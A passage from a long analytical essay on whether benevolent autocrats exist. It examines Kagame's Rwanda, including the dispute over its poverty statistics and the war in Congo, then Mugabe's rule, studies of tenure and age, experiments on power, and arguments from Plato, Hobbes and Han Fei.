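Another defence is that voters are impatient. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that to invest more, a government has to hold down what people consume now, which makes it unpopular. Park's steelworks took years to pay off, and a government facing an election might have spent the money on wages. Rizio and Skali cite a model by Daron Acemoglu in which rule by a wealthy elite can produce faster growth at first because taxes are lower. But the elite also keeps out competitors, so the economy falls behind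 as the best opportunities move to new industries. They also cite Papaioannou and Siourounis, who found that countries that became democracies grew about one percentage point a year faster than similar countries that did not.

Even autocrats who raise growth may not support the case for unlimited power. In a model by Besley and Kudamatsu, autocrats govern well when a powerful group can remove them for failing, and badly when they have made themselves impossible to remove. Some autocrats who raise growth may therefore be selfish but kept in check by their own elite, so the number who raise growth is at best an upper limit on the number who do so out of goodwill.

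### Growth after democracy

Some defenders accept all this and say that autocracy is right only for a poor country, which can become a democracy later. South Korea and Taiwan followed that order. After huge demonstrations in 1987, South Koreans won the right to elect their president directly. Chiang Ching-kuo lifted martial law in Taiwan the same year, and the Taiwanese elected their president for the first time in 1996. In both countries income per head more than doubled in the two decades after 1987. Growth slowed gradually as they caught up with richer countries, without the collapse that critics of democracy might have expected.

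The order of events doesn't show that the autocratic stage was necessary. South Korea grew fast under the Yushin constitution, but it also grew fast in the 1960s, when Park still had to win elections. Singapore has become richer than South Korea or Taiwan while Lee's party has stayed in power, so continued growth did not require democracy either.

Chiang Ching-kuo's last years are some of the better evidence about these rulers' values, because he loosened his own party's hold on power. In 1986 he let an illegal opposition party form without arresting its founders, and he had already said that no member of his family would succeed him. He was old and ill by then, and he also had reason to fear losing American support, since members of Congress were demanding reform and Taiwan depended on American weapons. But he had faced similar demands for years, and he still controlled the police and the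 army when he gave way.

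## Rwanda under Paul Kagame

Paul Kagame has governed Rwanda for longer than Park governed South Korea, and he is still in office. He commanded the rebel army that ended the genocide in July 1994, after Hutu extremists had killed some 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. He then served as vice-president and defence minister, with more real power than the president, and became president in 2000. His admirers regard him as a developmental autocrat like Lee Kuan Yew. His critics think his government has exaggerated its success at home, and UN investigators have found his army fighting in a neighbouring country.

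### Income and health since the genocide

Income per head, adjusted for prices, rose from $1,016 in 2000 to $3,060 in 2023, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Poverty Profile* (2025). That is growth of about 4.9 per cent a year. The World Bank's *Rwanda*, a review from April 2026, puts growth of the whole economy at 9.4 per cent in 2025. The country is still poor, and in 2023 about 39 per cent of its people lived on less than $3 a day.

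Part of this growth was recovery. The economy shrank by about half in 1994, and countries often grow fast after a war because people return to their farms and shops. Health had collapsed even earlier. EPAR (2024), a research group at the University of Washington, reports that violence and AIDS cut life expectancy by nearly 20 years between 1984 and 1990. Almost any government would therefore look successful in a comparison that starts in 1994.

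Before the genocide, about 150 in every 1,000 Rwandan children died before the age of five. The rate was 196 in the 2000 health survey and returned to about 150 by 2005, so the fall that followed, to 50 by 2015 and 45 by 2020, was more than a recovery from the genocide. But Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had similar rates in 2022, between 41 and 52, and Rwanda's life expectancy of 67.8 years is close to that of Uganda and Tanzania. Rwanda improved faster than these neighbours because it started further behind, and it has caught up with them but not overtaken them.

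Burundi is the closest comparison, since it has a similar size, ethnic mix and colonial past, and had its own civil war until 2005. Its child mortality was still 78 per 1,000 in 2017, and its income per head is less than a third of Rwanda's. Burundi was badly governed, so the gap may be due as much to the harm its rulers did as to the good Kagame did.

Rwanda's income per head grew about three and a half percentage points a year faster than that of sub-Saharan Africa between 2000 and 2023. Under the simplified shrinkage formula used earlier, Kagame would account for 52 per cent of the difference, or about 1.8 points a year, with a range from −0.2 to 3.9. He has probably raised growth, but the range just includes zero even after 23 good years, and the formula does not allow for recovery.

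Some public services reach most people. Health insurance covered 85.3 per cent of the population in 2023–24, up 11 percentage points in seven years, according to *EICV7*, the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's summary of its latest household survey. The share of households with electricity rose from 34 to 72 per cent. Schooling is less impressive. Primary schools have 50 per cent more pupils than there are children of primary age, because many start late or repeat years. The institute also found that literacy rose by only one point, to 87.7 per cent, between 2017 and 2024.

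### Contracts, party firms and aid

Since 2006 the mayors of Rwanda's 30 districts have signed yearly performance contracts, called *imihigo*, with Kagame. Each contract lists targets, such as kilometres of road or numbers of insured families. Evaluators score the results, and mayors who rank near the bottom may lose their jobs. The contracts make officials care about what the president cares about, which Frederick the Great failed to achieve with his own officials. They also give officials a reason to exaggerate their results, as Chinese officials did with their harvests, or to bully people. Rwandan officials have fined families without insurance and torn up crops that didn't fit the local plan.

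The health service provides the best evidence that paying for results can work. From 2006 the government paid some clinics according to what they achieved and gave others the same extra money without conditions. The first group delivered 23 per cent more babies than the second and saw many more young children for check-ups, but the share of children it fully vaccinated was no higher.

The ruling party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), also owns a large holding company, Crystal Ventures, with interests in construction, food and security. Defenders say this lets the party pay for its campaigns without bribes, and that its firms took risks after the genocide that nobody else would take. But private firms may struggle to compete with companies owned by the ruling party. The World Bank notes that tiny businesses dominate the economy and few of them grow. By regional standards, officials rarely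 ask ordinary Rwandans for bribes. Rwanda tied with Botswana for third-best in Africa in Transparency International's 2024 corruption index, behind Seychelles and Cape Verde.

Foreign aid paid for much of the progress in health. Between the genocide and 2019, the World Bank alone committed more than $4 billion, according to a Financial Times investigation republished by BusinessDay. *Lies, damned lies and statistics* (2015), by the Belgian scholar Filip Reyntjens in African Arguments, quotes the economist Angus Deaton, who accuses Kagame of "farming" Rwandan children by letting more of them live in exchange for support for his oppressive rule. Such aid gives even an indifferent ruler a reason to build clinics, as the tax on healthy workers did in the simple model.

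### The dispute over poverty

Donors reward reported results, so it matters whether the reports are true. Poverty fell slowly in the early 2000s and then sharply up to 2011, according to *The recent evolution of consumption poverty in Rwanda*. The main dispute is about how poverty changed after 2011.

In August 2015, four months before a referendum on letting Kagame stay in office, the statistics institute announced that poverty had fallen from 44.9 per cent in 2011 to 39.1 per cent in 2014. It had changed the basket of food used to set the poverty line. Reyntjens pointed out that the new basket contained at least 70 per cent less sweet potato, potato and banana, which lowered the line by about 19 per cent, and that the institute had not applied the lower line to 2011. When he did, he got a poverty rate of 33 per cent for that year, which implied a rise of six points by 2014. He called the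 calculation crude. But a source told the Financial Times that Oxford Policy Management, the British consultancy helping with the survey, had also found an increase, and had left without signing off the report after the government rejected its finding.

The institute tried again in 2016. It kept the 2014 line of 159,375 francs a year and converted people's 2011 consumption into 2014 prices. This time it found that poverty had fallen by 6.9 points, but the result depends on how much prices had risen. A lower estimate of inflation makes more people count as poor in 2011, so the fall in poverty looks larger. Suppose a family consumed 140,000 francs' worth of goods per adult in 2011. In 2014 prices, that is about 146,000 francs if prices rose by 4.2 per cent, which puts the family below the line, but about 172,000 if they rose by 23 per cent, which puts it above.

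Anonymous researchers writing for ROAPE, the website of the *Review of African Political Economy*, reran the calculation on the institute's data with different inflation rates.

| Source of the price rise, 2011–14 | Price rise | Poverty in 2011 | Poverty in 2014 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the institute's data | 4.2% | 46.0% | 39.1% | −6.9 |
| Stated in the institute's report | 13.8% | 40.5% | 39.1% | −1.4 |
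| National consumer price index | 23% | 35.1% | 39.1% | +4.0 |
| Food prices in the household survey | 32% | 32.4% | 39.1% | +6.7 |
| Food prices from the agriculture ministry | 36.6% | 29.8% | 39.1% | +9.3 |

The World Bank sided with the government, and its economists Fatima and Yoshida supported the official trend in *Revisiting the Poverty Trend in Rwanda* (2018). In its *Q&A on Rwanda Poverty Statistics* (2019), the Bank reported no clear sign of errors or manipulation and noted that the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda had published its data. It also acknowledged that the gap between inflation figures of 23 per cent and about 5 per cent needed more research. After the Financial Times repeated the critics' calculation, the World Bank (2019) replied that the national index was the wrong measure because poor people buy different things. The institute denied using any single inflation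 rate, since it adjusts prices for each household, month and province.

The critics have the stronger argument. As ROAPE's *The Rwandan Debacle* points out, poor people may buy cheaper food, but its price doesn't necessarily rise more slowly. In the institute's own index, prices outside the capital hardly moved between October 2011 and October 2013, and neither reply explains how that could be right. This makes the official fall in poverty hard to believe, though it doesn't prove deliberate fraud. The critics' further claim, that more than 60 per cent of Rwandans were poor by 2019, is also hard to believe. The share of young children who were too short for their age, usually because of poor diet and illness, fell from 44 per cent in 2010 to 38 per cent in 2015 and 33 per cent in 2020. Better health care may explain some of that fall, but the share would probably have risen if the country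 had been sinking rapidly into poverty.

The latest survey, from 2023–24, found 27.4 per cent of people in poverty. The institute had again changed its questions and poverty line, but this time it re-estimated the earlier figure. It used the 2024 data to work out how consumption varies with things that both surveys had measured in the same way, then used these to estimate what each household had consumed in 2017. This gave a poverty rate of 39.8 per cent for 2017, which implies a fall of 12.4 points in seven years. The method largely avoids the disputed price index because it predicts consumption in 2024 prices. But if poor families got electricity, for example, because the government extended the grid rather than because they had become richer, a model that uses electricity to predict consumption will make the families of 2017 look too poor and the fall too large.

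The World Bank accepts the new figures, but it isn't an independent judge of them. The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Methodological Note* (2025) thanks the bank's staff for technical help, including Yoshida, who had defended the earlier figures. A real fall in poverty since 2017 is still likely, because the share of adults in work also rose from 44 to 54 per cent.

### Opponents and elections

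Rwandans have gained much less political freedom than income. Patrick Karegeya, Kagame's former head of foreign intelligence, fled to South Africa, helped found an opposition party, and was strangled in a Johannesburg hotel at the end of 2013. The government denied involvement, but Kagame said soon afterwards that people who betray Rwanda face consequences. Victoire Ingabire, an opposition leader, returned from exile in 2010 to run for president and spent eight years in prison. The authorities arrested her again in June 2025.

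In the referendum of December 2015, an official 98 per cent voted to let Kagame run again despite the two-term limit. He could stay until 2034, forty years after he took power. In July 2024 he won 99.2 per cent of the vote against two little-known candidates, after the authorities had kept Ingabire and another prominent critic, Diane Rwigara, off the ballot. It is hard to tell from such a result how popular he is, although he may well be popular.

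Fear also affects what the government can learn. De Schutter's UN report on a May 2025 visit, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2026), noted self-censorship and urged the government to hold a genuine dialogue with its people. The government replied in *Rwanda's Statement during the Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* that parts of the analysis should take more account of the country's circumstances.

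### The war in eastern Congo

Most of the deaths connected with Kagame's rule may have occurred outside Rwanda. After the genocide, many of its perpetrators regrouped in refugee camps across the border in what was then Zaire. Kagame's army invaded in 1996 to break up the camps, helped overthrow Mobutu, and invaded again in 1998. A UN inquiry reported in 2010 that Rwandan troops and their allies had killed tens of thousands of Hutu refugees, many of them women and children.

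Rwanda has since backed a series of rebel groups in the region. The latest, M23, captured the cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025. A UN group of experts estimated that 3,000 to 4,000 Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside it and concluded that Rwanda directed its operations. The experts also traced at least 150 tonnes of smuggled coltan, an ore used in electronics, from mines under M23's control to Rwanda. The UN human rights office reported that M23 fighters, with help from Rwandan soldiers, killed at least 319 civilians in four villages in July 2025. Rwanda denies controlling M23 and says it is defending itself against a militia founded by some of the perpetrators of the genocide. That militia exists, but M23 has taken far more territory than that defence would require.

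Rwanda and Congo signed a peace agreement in Washington in June 2025, and Kagame and the Congolese president, Félix Tshisekedi, confirmed it there on 4 December. Within a week M23 had taken another city, Uvira. It withdrew under American pressure, but fighting elsewhere continued into 2026.

### Whether to count people outside the border

The Congolese should count here, even though the question is how a ruler's values affect the ruled. A border is a poor reason to ignore a death that a ruler causes, and it hardly matters in Goma, where people live under a force that Rwanda directs. Kagame might give Rwandans' welfare a great deal of weight and foreigners' welfare none, as many of the European kings who conquered their neighbours may have done.

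Counting deaths in Congo can reverse the verdict on Kagame. Rwanda has roughly 400,000 births a year. If he deserves credit for the whole gap in child mortality with Burundi, about 30 deaths per 1,000 births, he saves about 12,000 children a year. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the war and its aftermath caused 5.4 million deaths in Congo between 1998 and 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. Critics think the true figure may be less than half of that, and many armies and militias share the blame. But if Kagame were responsible for a tenth of even half the estimate, that would be 270,000 deaths, more than the number of children saved in twenty years. These inputs are too uncertain to settle the verdict, but they show that leaving out Congo is a major simplification. It seems best to report the totals for Rwanda and its neighbours separately, so that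 a gain for Rwandans doesn't hide a loss elsewhere.

### Kagame's aims or his group's survival

Kagame may want Rwandans to be healthy and prosperous. His government has given health insurance to poor farmers who could never threaten it, which Obiang's government did not do despite having far more money per head. Alternatively, Kagame's narrow ruling group may need growth to survive. Many RPF leaders are Tutsi who grew up as refugees in Uganda, and Tutsi are usually thought to make up about 15 per cent of the population. These leaders can't rely on ethnic loyalty to win over the majority, they remember the genocide of Tutsi under Hutu extremists, and Rwanda has no oil. Doner, Ritchie and Slater attributed growth in South Korea and Taiwan to a similar combination of threats and scarce resources.

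Neither explanation accounts well for the war. After M23 took Goma, several donors suspended aid to Rwanda. A ruler who put his subjects' welfare or economic growth first would have had good reason to pull back. Kagame evidently wanted something else more, whether security, minerals or influence.

The loss of aid provides a test of Deaton's explanation. *Rwanda must avoid balancing budget on the backs of the poor*, a UN press release republished by the EU-Africa Chamber, reports that grants fell by about 1 per cent of national income in the 2025 budget year, partly because the United States cut its aid worldwide. It also reports that the government has promised to reduce its deficit from 6.9 to 3.3 per cent within two years. If Kagame protects rural clinics when donors no longer pay for them, and cuts prestige projects or the army instead, the explanation will look weaker. The early signs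 are mixed, since most of the cuts have fallen on investment and on purchases of goods and services, but official charges for health care have gone up.

Kagame's treatment of bad news is also evidence of his values, because a ruler who wants to end poverty needs accurate figures even when they are unflattering. The government's reported rejection of the consultants' finding in 2015 is what one would expect from a ruler who mainly wanted to impress donors, although the government also published the data that let critics check its claims. The next household survey is due in 2026–27, and if its results are disappointing, whether the government publishes them will be further evidence.

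A change of leader would provide more evidence. If another RPF president faced the same threats and ran the health service as well, the group's need to survive would be the more likely explanation. If services got worse while the threats and the party stayed the same, Kagame himself must have mattered, but it would still be unclear whether Rwanda had lost his goodwill or his skill.

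## Robert Mugabe and the effects of very long rule

Kagame may rule for many more years, and rulers don't always govern at the end of a long reign as they did at the start. Robert Mugabe, who led Zimbabwe from independence in 1980 until the army forced him out in 2017, is the usual example of a ruler spoiled by power. But the massacres of 1983 to 1987 don't fit the common account, in which he governed generously and well for nearly twenty years and then wrecked the country to stay in office.

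### Schools, clinics and massacres

Mugabe was a schoolteacher who spent about ten years in prison for opposing white minority rule in Rhodesia, as Zimbabwe was then called. He later led one of the two guerrilla movements that fought the white government. When he won the election of 1980, many white people expected revenge, but he appealed for reconciliation, appointed two white ministers and kept the old regime's intelligence chief in his job.

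The number of children in primary school rose from about 0.8 million in 1979 to about 2.2 million in 1985, and the number in secondary school from 66,000 to nearly half a million. The government made health care free for people on low incomes and vaccinated far more children. Child mortality fell by roughly a quarter over the decade.

In October 1980, six months after independence, Mugabe arranged for North Korea to train a new army unit, the Fifth Brigade, which answered to him rather than to the normal army command. In January 1983 he sent it into Matabeleland, the home of the Ndebele minority and the stronghold of his main rival, Joshua Nkomo. Armed dissidents, some backed by South Africa, were active there, but they probably never numbered more than a few hundred. The brigade killed mostly civilians. In early 1984 the army also closed shops and blocked food deliveries in the south of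 the region during a drought. Estimates of the dead in these massacres, known as the Gukurahundi, run from several thousand to 20,000. The violence ended in December 1987, when Nkomo agreed to merge his party into Mugabe's.

It seems more likely that Mugabe was already willing to kill to defeat a rival when he took office than that power corrupted him. He arranged for the brigade within months of taking office and used it within three years, so power would have had to corrupt him very quickly. In a 1976 broadcast he had said that "our votes must go together with our guns". The schools and clinics also kept expanding while the brigade was killing people, so his best and worst conduct overlapped.

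Mugabe seemed to become a worse ruler partly because foreigners noticed his later victims more than his earlier ones. Britain gave him an honorary knighthood in 1994, seven years after the massacres ended, and took it back in 2008.

### Land seizures and hyperinflation

The economy did get much worse, however. In 1997 Mugabe gave veterans of the independence war large payments that the government could not afford, and the currency collapsed. The following year he sent troops to fight in Congo. In February 2000 voters rejected a new constitution that would have strengthened his powers and let the government take white-owned farms without paying for the land. Within weeks, war veterans and party supporters began to occupy the farms, and the police mostly stood by.

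About 4,000 white farmers had owned much of the best land, largely because colonial governments had taken it from Africans, so the case for redistribution was strong. Well over 100,000 families received plots, and some did well. But hundreds of thousands of farm workers lost their jobs, exports collapsed and the central bank printed money to cover the government's spending. Official annual inflation was 231 million per cent in July 2008. The economy had shrunk by more than 40 per cent in a decade, and a cholera epidemic that began that August killed more than 4,000 people. Life expectancy had fallen from about 60 in the late 1980s to about 44 in the early 2000s, but AIDS caused most of that fall and would have done great damage under any ruler.

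Mugabe came second in the first round of the 2008 presidential election. His supporters then beat and killed opposition activists until his opponent withdrew from the second round. In November 2017 he dismissed his vice-president, apparently so that his wife, Grace, could succeed him. The army detained him, and six days later he resigned, aged 93.

### Five explanations for worse conduct

A ruler's conduct may get worse because power changes his character or reveals the character he already had. It may also get worse because he receives worse information, faces more danger if he loses office, or becomes too old to care about the distant future. In the simple model of a ruler's choices, only a change of character changes *a*, the weight he gives to his subjects' welfare.

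Mugabe's early generosity is weak evidence that his character was better then, because he had good reason to be generous. The independence settlement protected white farmers' land for ten years and reserved seats in parliament for white voters. He needed the farmers' exports and foreign aid, and white-ruled South Africa could have attacked. The Ndebele had no such protection. His treatment of each group was therefore roughly what one would expect if power revealed his character rather than changed it, although he had been a teacher and may well have valued schools for their own sake.

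The years after 2008 support this view. Early in 2009 the government let people use foreign currency, and the opposition took over the finance ministry in a power-sharing government. Hyperinflation stopped, and the economy grew by more than 10 per cent a year from 2010 to 2012. By then Mugabe was in his late eighties and had ruled for about thirty years. If a permanent change in his character caused the collapse, the recovery is hard to explain unless the new constraints mattered more than his character.

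Ignorance is a poor excuse for the massacres, because Catholic bishops gave Mugabe evidence of the killings in March 1983, almost a year before the food blockade. Ignorance explains a little more of what happened afterwards. The referendum defeat of 2000 seems to have surprised him, which suggests that nobody had told him how unpopular he was. But he also heard good economic advice and punished people for giving it. In 2002 his finance minister, Simba Makoni, wanted to devalue the currency. Mugabe called supporters of devaluation saboteurs, and Makoni left the cabinet that August.

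Fear of losing office explains his later violence better. After 1983 a new government might have put him on trial for the massacres. An amnesty in 1988 covered the soldiers, but a hostile parliament could have repealed it. This danger can't explain the massacres themselves, because they created it. It does help to explain why he responded to the defeats of 2000 and 2008 with force. (Some people conclude that a ruler whose power was completely secure would treat his subjects better.)

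Mugabe was 76 when the farm occupations began and, like Olson's roving bandit, may not have expected to live with the long-term damage. But he also faced a parliamentary election in June 2000, which would have given a younger ruler the same reason to hurry, and he went on to rule for another 17 years. He was only 58 when he sent the Fifth Brigade into Matabeleland.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe coined the term "dictator's dilemma" for a problem that grows with a ruler's power. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him. He knows this, so he can't trust their praise or be sure who is loyal. Spending on repression makes the problem worse, and buying loyalty is expensive.

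Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a policy is failing, and that the official in charge always reports success when it is working. If it is failing, an official who feels safe will admit this nine times out of ten, so a good report lowers the chance of failure to about 6 per cent. A frightened official will admit it only one time in ten, so the same report lowers the chance only to about 38 per cent. Mao's officials gave unreliable good reports of this kind when they exaggerated their harvests.

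*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) describes how the problem may grow over time. Many dictators begin as the leader of a team. As they lose trust in its other members, they remove them and rely more on relatives and flatterers, and their decisions get worse. Mugabe's last years in power fit this description, since he dismissed one vice-president in 2014 and another in 2017 while his wife rose in the party. His suspicion was reasonable, however. *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2023) points out that members of the military and government have removed most of the dictators who lost power, far more than civilian protesters have.

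*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other until subordinates who know better cannot stop a disaster. A ruler in such a system can harm his subjects more each year even if he cares about them as much as ever.

### Years in office

Papaioannou and van Zanden also tested whether economies do worse the longer a ruler stays, using data on 55 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Each extra year in office was associated with 0.13 percentage points less growth in income per head. After twenty years, the reduction is more than 2.6 points. If growth fell steadily like this, people would be about a fifth poorer after twenty years than if it had stayed at its first-year rate. Inflation was also higher under long-serving rulers, and democratic institutions were weaker.

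The effect varied a good deal between groups of countries, as the next table shows. The figures for one-party regimes and old states combine two of their estimates.

| Group | Change in yearly growth for each extra year in office, in points |
|---|---|
| All 55 countries | −0.13 |
| Monarchies | −0.10 |
| One-party regimes | −0.21 |
| Young states | −0.22 |
| Old states | +0.07 |

In old states such as Egypt and Ethiopia, long rule did no visible harm, perhaps because established institutions limited what one man could do. The effect was also absent in oil producers, where growth depends heavily on the oil price. Zimbabwe is a young state, but the assumption that growth falls by the same amount each year is clearly wrong for a ruler who lasts as long as Mugabe. If growth had fallen by 0.22 percentage points a year, it would have been about eight points lower in his last year than in his first,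 but the economy was growing modestly when he fell.

These estimates allow for lasting differences between countries but not between rulers. If the most ruthless rulers last longest and are bad for growth from the start, long tenure will go with slow growth even if no ruler ever changes. The explanation is also uncertain, because the same decline in growth is compatible with several causes. The 2012 paper emphasised poor information and a ruler's shorter time horizon near the end. The journal version, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014), instead combined poor information with the "winner effect", a change in personality that success is supposed to cause.

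### Age

To control for differences between rulers, *No Country for Old Men* (Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, 2011) compared each dictator with himself at other ages, using dictators from 116 countries. It found that growth falls as a dictator's time horizon gets shorter. The economist Christian Bjørnskov (2021) writes in *Gamle diktatorer viser os…* ("Old dictators show us…") that annual growth typically drops by one percentage point between a dictator's sixtieth and seventieth birthdays.

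That figure is less certain than it looks. Because every ruler gets a year older each calendar year, a study that removes the average for each ruler and for each year can't detect a steady decline with age that all rulers share. It can only detect whether growth falls faster at some ages than at others, so the estimated size of the total decline depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

A ruler's old age may even reduce violence. *Alternation through Death* (2018), which covers 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, found that violent rebellion was less likely under older dictators, whose opponents can wait for them to die.

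If rulers get worse with age or tenure, growth should recover more after an old or long-serving ruler dies. Jones and Olken found no such pattern among leaders who died in office, even when they allowed the effect to differ between autocrats and democrats. They also cite Clague and colleagues, who found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat stays in power.

But the test could easily have missed a real effect, because it included only 29 autocrats. Changes in growth after autocrats' deaths had a standard deviation of nearly five percentage points, and years in office have a standard deviation of about eight years in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data. Given this variation, a decline in growth of 0.13 percentage points per year in office would be statistically significant only about one time in four. The evidence that long rule slows growth is suggestive, especially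 for young states without oil, and the results from autocrats' deaths do little to refute it.

### Personalisation and repression

Long rule often goes with personalisation, in which a ruler takes over powers that once belonged to a party, army or cabinet. CNAS (2021), an American research institute, reports that personalist regimes grew from 23 per cent of autocracies in 1988 to 40 per cent in 2010.

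Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared economic growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Growth averaged 2.40 per cent a year in democracies, 2.31 per cent in autocracies where institutions shared power, and 1.37 per cent in personalist autocracies. In their more careful estimates, too, any slower growth under autocracy was concentrated in personalist regimes. They link this slower growth to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

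*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that repression increases as a ruler concentrates power. Blattman and colleagues say that personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than other autocracies. Both can be right, because a ruler may become more repressive as he takes control of his party and still repress people less thoroughly than a disciplined ruling party does elsewhere.

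Mugabe's case fits only partly. His worst repression came before the end of 1987, when he became executive president and gained far greater formal powers. But he had already taken personal control of the Fifth Brigade, the force that mattered most.

### Experiments on power

Historical studies can't easily separate the effect of power from the kind of person who seeks it, but experiments can do so by giving people power at random. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) used games with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. They could help the group, or increase their own earnings in a way that cost the group more than they gained. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders were more likely to take the selfish options when they had more followers, and when they had more freedom to choose.

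The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. People who had scored higher for honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was greatest among powerful leaders who also had high testosterone at the start.

These results show that power can make ordinary people behave worse, but they don't clearly show that it changes what people want. Leaders with more freedom had more ways to profit, so they might have taken more even if their values hadn't changed. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) supports the idea that power reveals character. It found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

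Other well-known findings in this field have not held up. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported, from a study of 42 people, that briefly holding expansive "power poses" raised testosterone and risk-taking. Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people and found neither effect, although the poses did make people say they felt more powerful. In 2006 Galinsky and colleagues reported that thinking about having power made people worse at seeing another person's point of view. Many Labs 3, a replication project at about twenty universities, tested this in 2016 and did not find the effect. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards soon mistreated students playing prisoners, but the historian Thibault Le Texier later found records showing that the organisers had told the guards how to behave. Given these failures, Bendahan's result on testosterone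 needs replication, since it depends on a combination of two factors in a fairly small sample.

We could learn little about decades of rule even from a solid result. The participants held power for minutes, over sums that would hardly change anyone's life. They had no flatterers, no rivals who might kill them, and hadn't fought their way to the top, whereas Mugabe had survived prison, a war and struggles within his own party before he held any office. The experiments may underestimate the effect of power because they are so short, or overestimate it because taking a few extra francs from strangers in a game is much easier than harming people one has to govern for years.

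### Acton's letter

Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in an April 1887 letter to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican historian. Acton thought Creighton's history of the papacy was too lenient towards popes who had supported persecution. He objected to judging popes and kings more favourably than other people, and thought historians should be more suspicious of people the more power they had.

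This holds up well as advice about judging rulers. Foreign governments that gave Mugabe the benefit of the doubt in 1983 had less excuse than they later claimed, since journalists and churchmen were reporting the killings at the time. Acton also wrote in the same passage that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence and no authority, and that authority makes them worse, so he wasn't claiming that power ruins good people.

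The evidence supports Lord Acton's claim that great men are almost always bad men better than his claim that power corrupts. Mugabe was ready to use violence before he had power, and growth under long-serving rulers may decline because of fear, bad information or a short time horizon, without any change in their values. "Power tends to corrupt" is about as strong a claim as the experiments allow, and Chiang Ching-kuo's last years in Taiwan suggest that "absolute power corrupts absolutely" goes too far.

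## The case against the good despot, from Plato to Mill

Even if power does not always corrupt, people may still be wrong to want a good despotism, meaning unlimited rule by one wise, benevolent person. Some critics argue that anyone who tries to set one up will get a bad despot sooner or later. Others argue that even a perfect despot would harm or wrong the subjects. A better way of choosing rulers might answer the first objection, but it would not answer the second.

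### Plato's expert ruler

In the *Republic*, Plato argues that cities will have no rest from evils until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy. He compares a democracy to a ship where sailors who have never learned navigation fight over the helm and dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. His rulers train until they are fifty and may own almost nothing, which removes some of the usual reasons for misusing power.

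In the *Statesman*, Plato goes further and frees the ruler from law. The main speaker says that ruling is a kind of expertise, and that a government is right if the ruler has it, whether or not the subjects consent. We call someone a physician because he knows how to heal, even if he cuts or burns us against our will. An expert ruler may likewise kill or banish citizens if this makes the state better. Law is a poor substitute because it gives everyone the same order, like a trainer who sets one exercise for a whole class. Holding an expert ruler to written law would be as ridiculous as making a physician who returns early from abroad follow the instructions he left behind, even though conditions have changed.

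Plato concentrates on the ruler's skill. A full defence of good despotism needs several more premises:

1. Ruling is a skill, and a few people have far more of it than everyone else.
2. A country can find such a person and put him in power.
3. He will go on using his power for his subjects' good.
4. He will decide better if no law or assembly can overrule him.
5. The benefits will outlast him.
6. His subjects lose nothing important by having no say.

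### Whether a good ruler stays good

Plato himself later gave up the premise that a good ruler will stay good. The argument of Plato's *Laws*, his last and longest dialogue, runs roughly as follows:

1. Ruling well means putting the public good before one's own.
2. Human nature always pulls people towards selfishness and pleasure.
3. A ruler who answers to nobody has nothing outside himself to resist this pull.
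4. He will therefore put himself first in the end, even if he knew better when he started.

The same dialogue tells a myth in which the god Cronos foresaw this problem and appointed spirits to rule human cities, just as people, not other oxen, are put in charge of oxen. There are no such spirits now, so Plato wants law to take their place and magistrates to serve it. He still calls law second best, because a person with a divine gift for seeing the truth would need no laws, but he thinks there are hardly any such people. He had already moved in this direction in the *Statesman*, where he says that breaking laws based on long experience would be a worse error than following them too rigidly. Plato thus kept his ideal but changed his mind about what to expect from human beings.

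"Always" is too strong, as Chiang Ching-kuo's last years suggest. But the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes replied more boldly that a king does not need to be good. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argues that a monarch's private interest is the same as the public's, because no king can be rich, glorious or safe if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to fight. He adds that a member of an assembly may gain more from corruption or civil war than from the country's prosperity.

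If Hobbes is right, a ruler's values hardly matter. Olson's theory of the encompassing interest is a modern version of this idea, and both fail in cases such as Leopold's Congo and Obiang's Equatorial Guinea. A king can also win glory in a war that leaves his subjects worse off. John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, added that a self-interested ruler protects his subjects from each other as he would protect his working animals, out of love for himself and the profit they bring, which means the protection ends when they stop being profitable.

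Hobbes also replied, more modestly, that the worst inconveniences of absolute power were slight compared with the miseries of civil war. That may be a good reason for people in a collapsing state to accept a despot, but it is no reason to prefer one to a stable government with limited powers.

### Han Fei's mediocre rulers

Han Fei, a Chinese thinker who died in 233 BCE, attacked the hope of finding a good ruler at all. He was no friend of liberty. In his view the ruler had to keep sole control of rewards and punishments or his ministers would overthrow him. But he expected little of the men who inherited thrones:

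1. Great sages and monstrous tyrants each appear about once in a thousand generations, and nearly all rulers fall somewhere between them.
2. A state that needs a sage on the throne will be badly governed nearly all the time.
3. A state whose laws and offices work under a mediocre ruler will be well governed nearly all the time.
4. People who design a state should therefore plan for a mediocre ruler.

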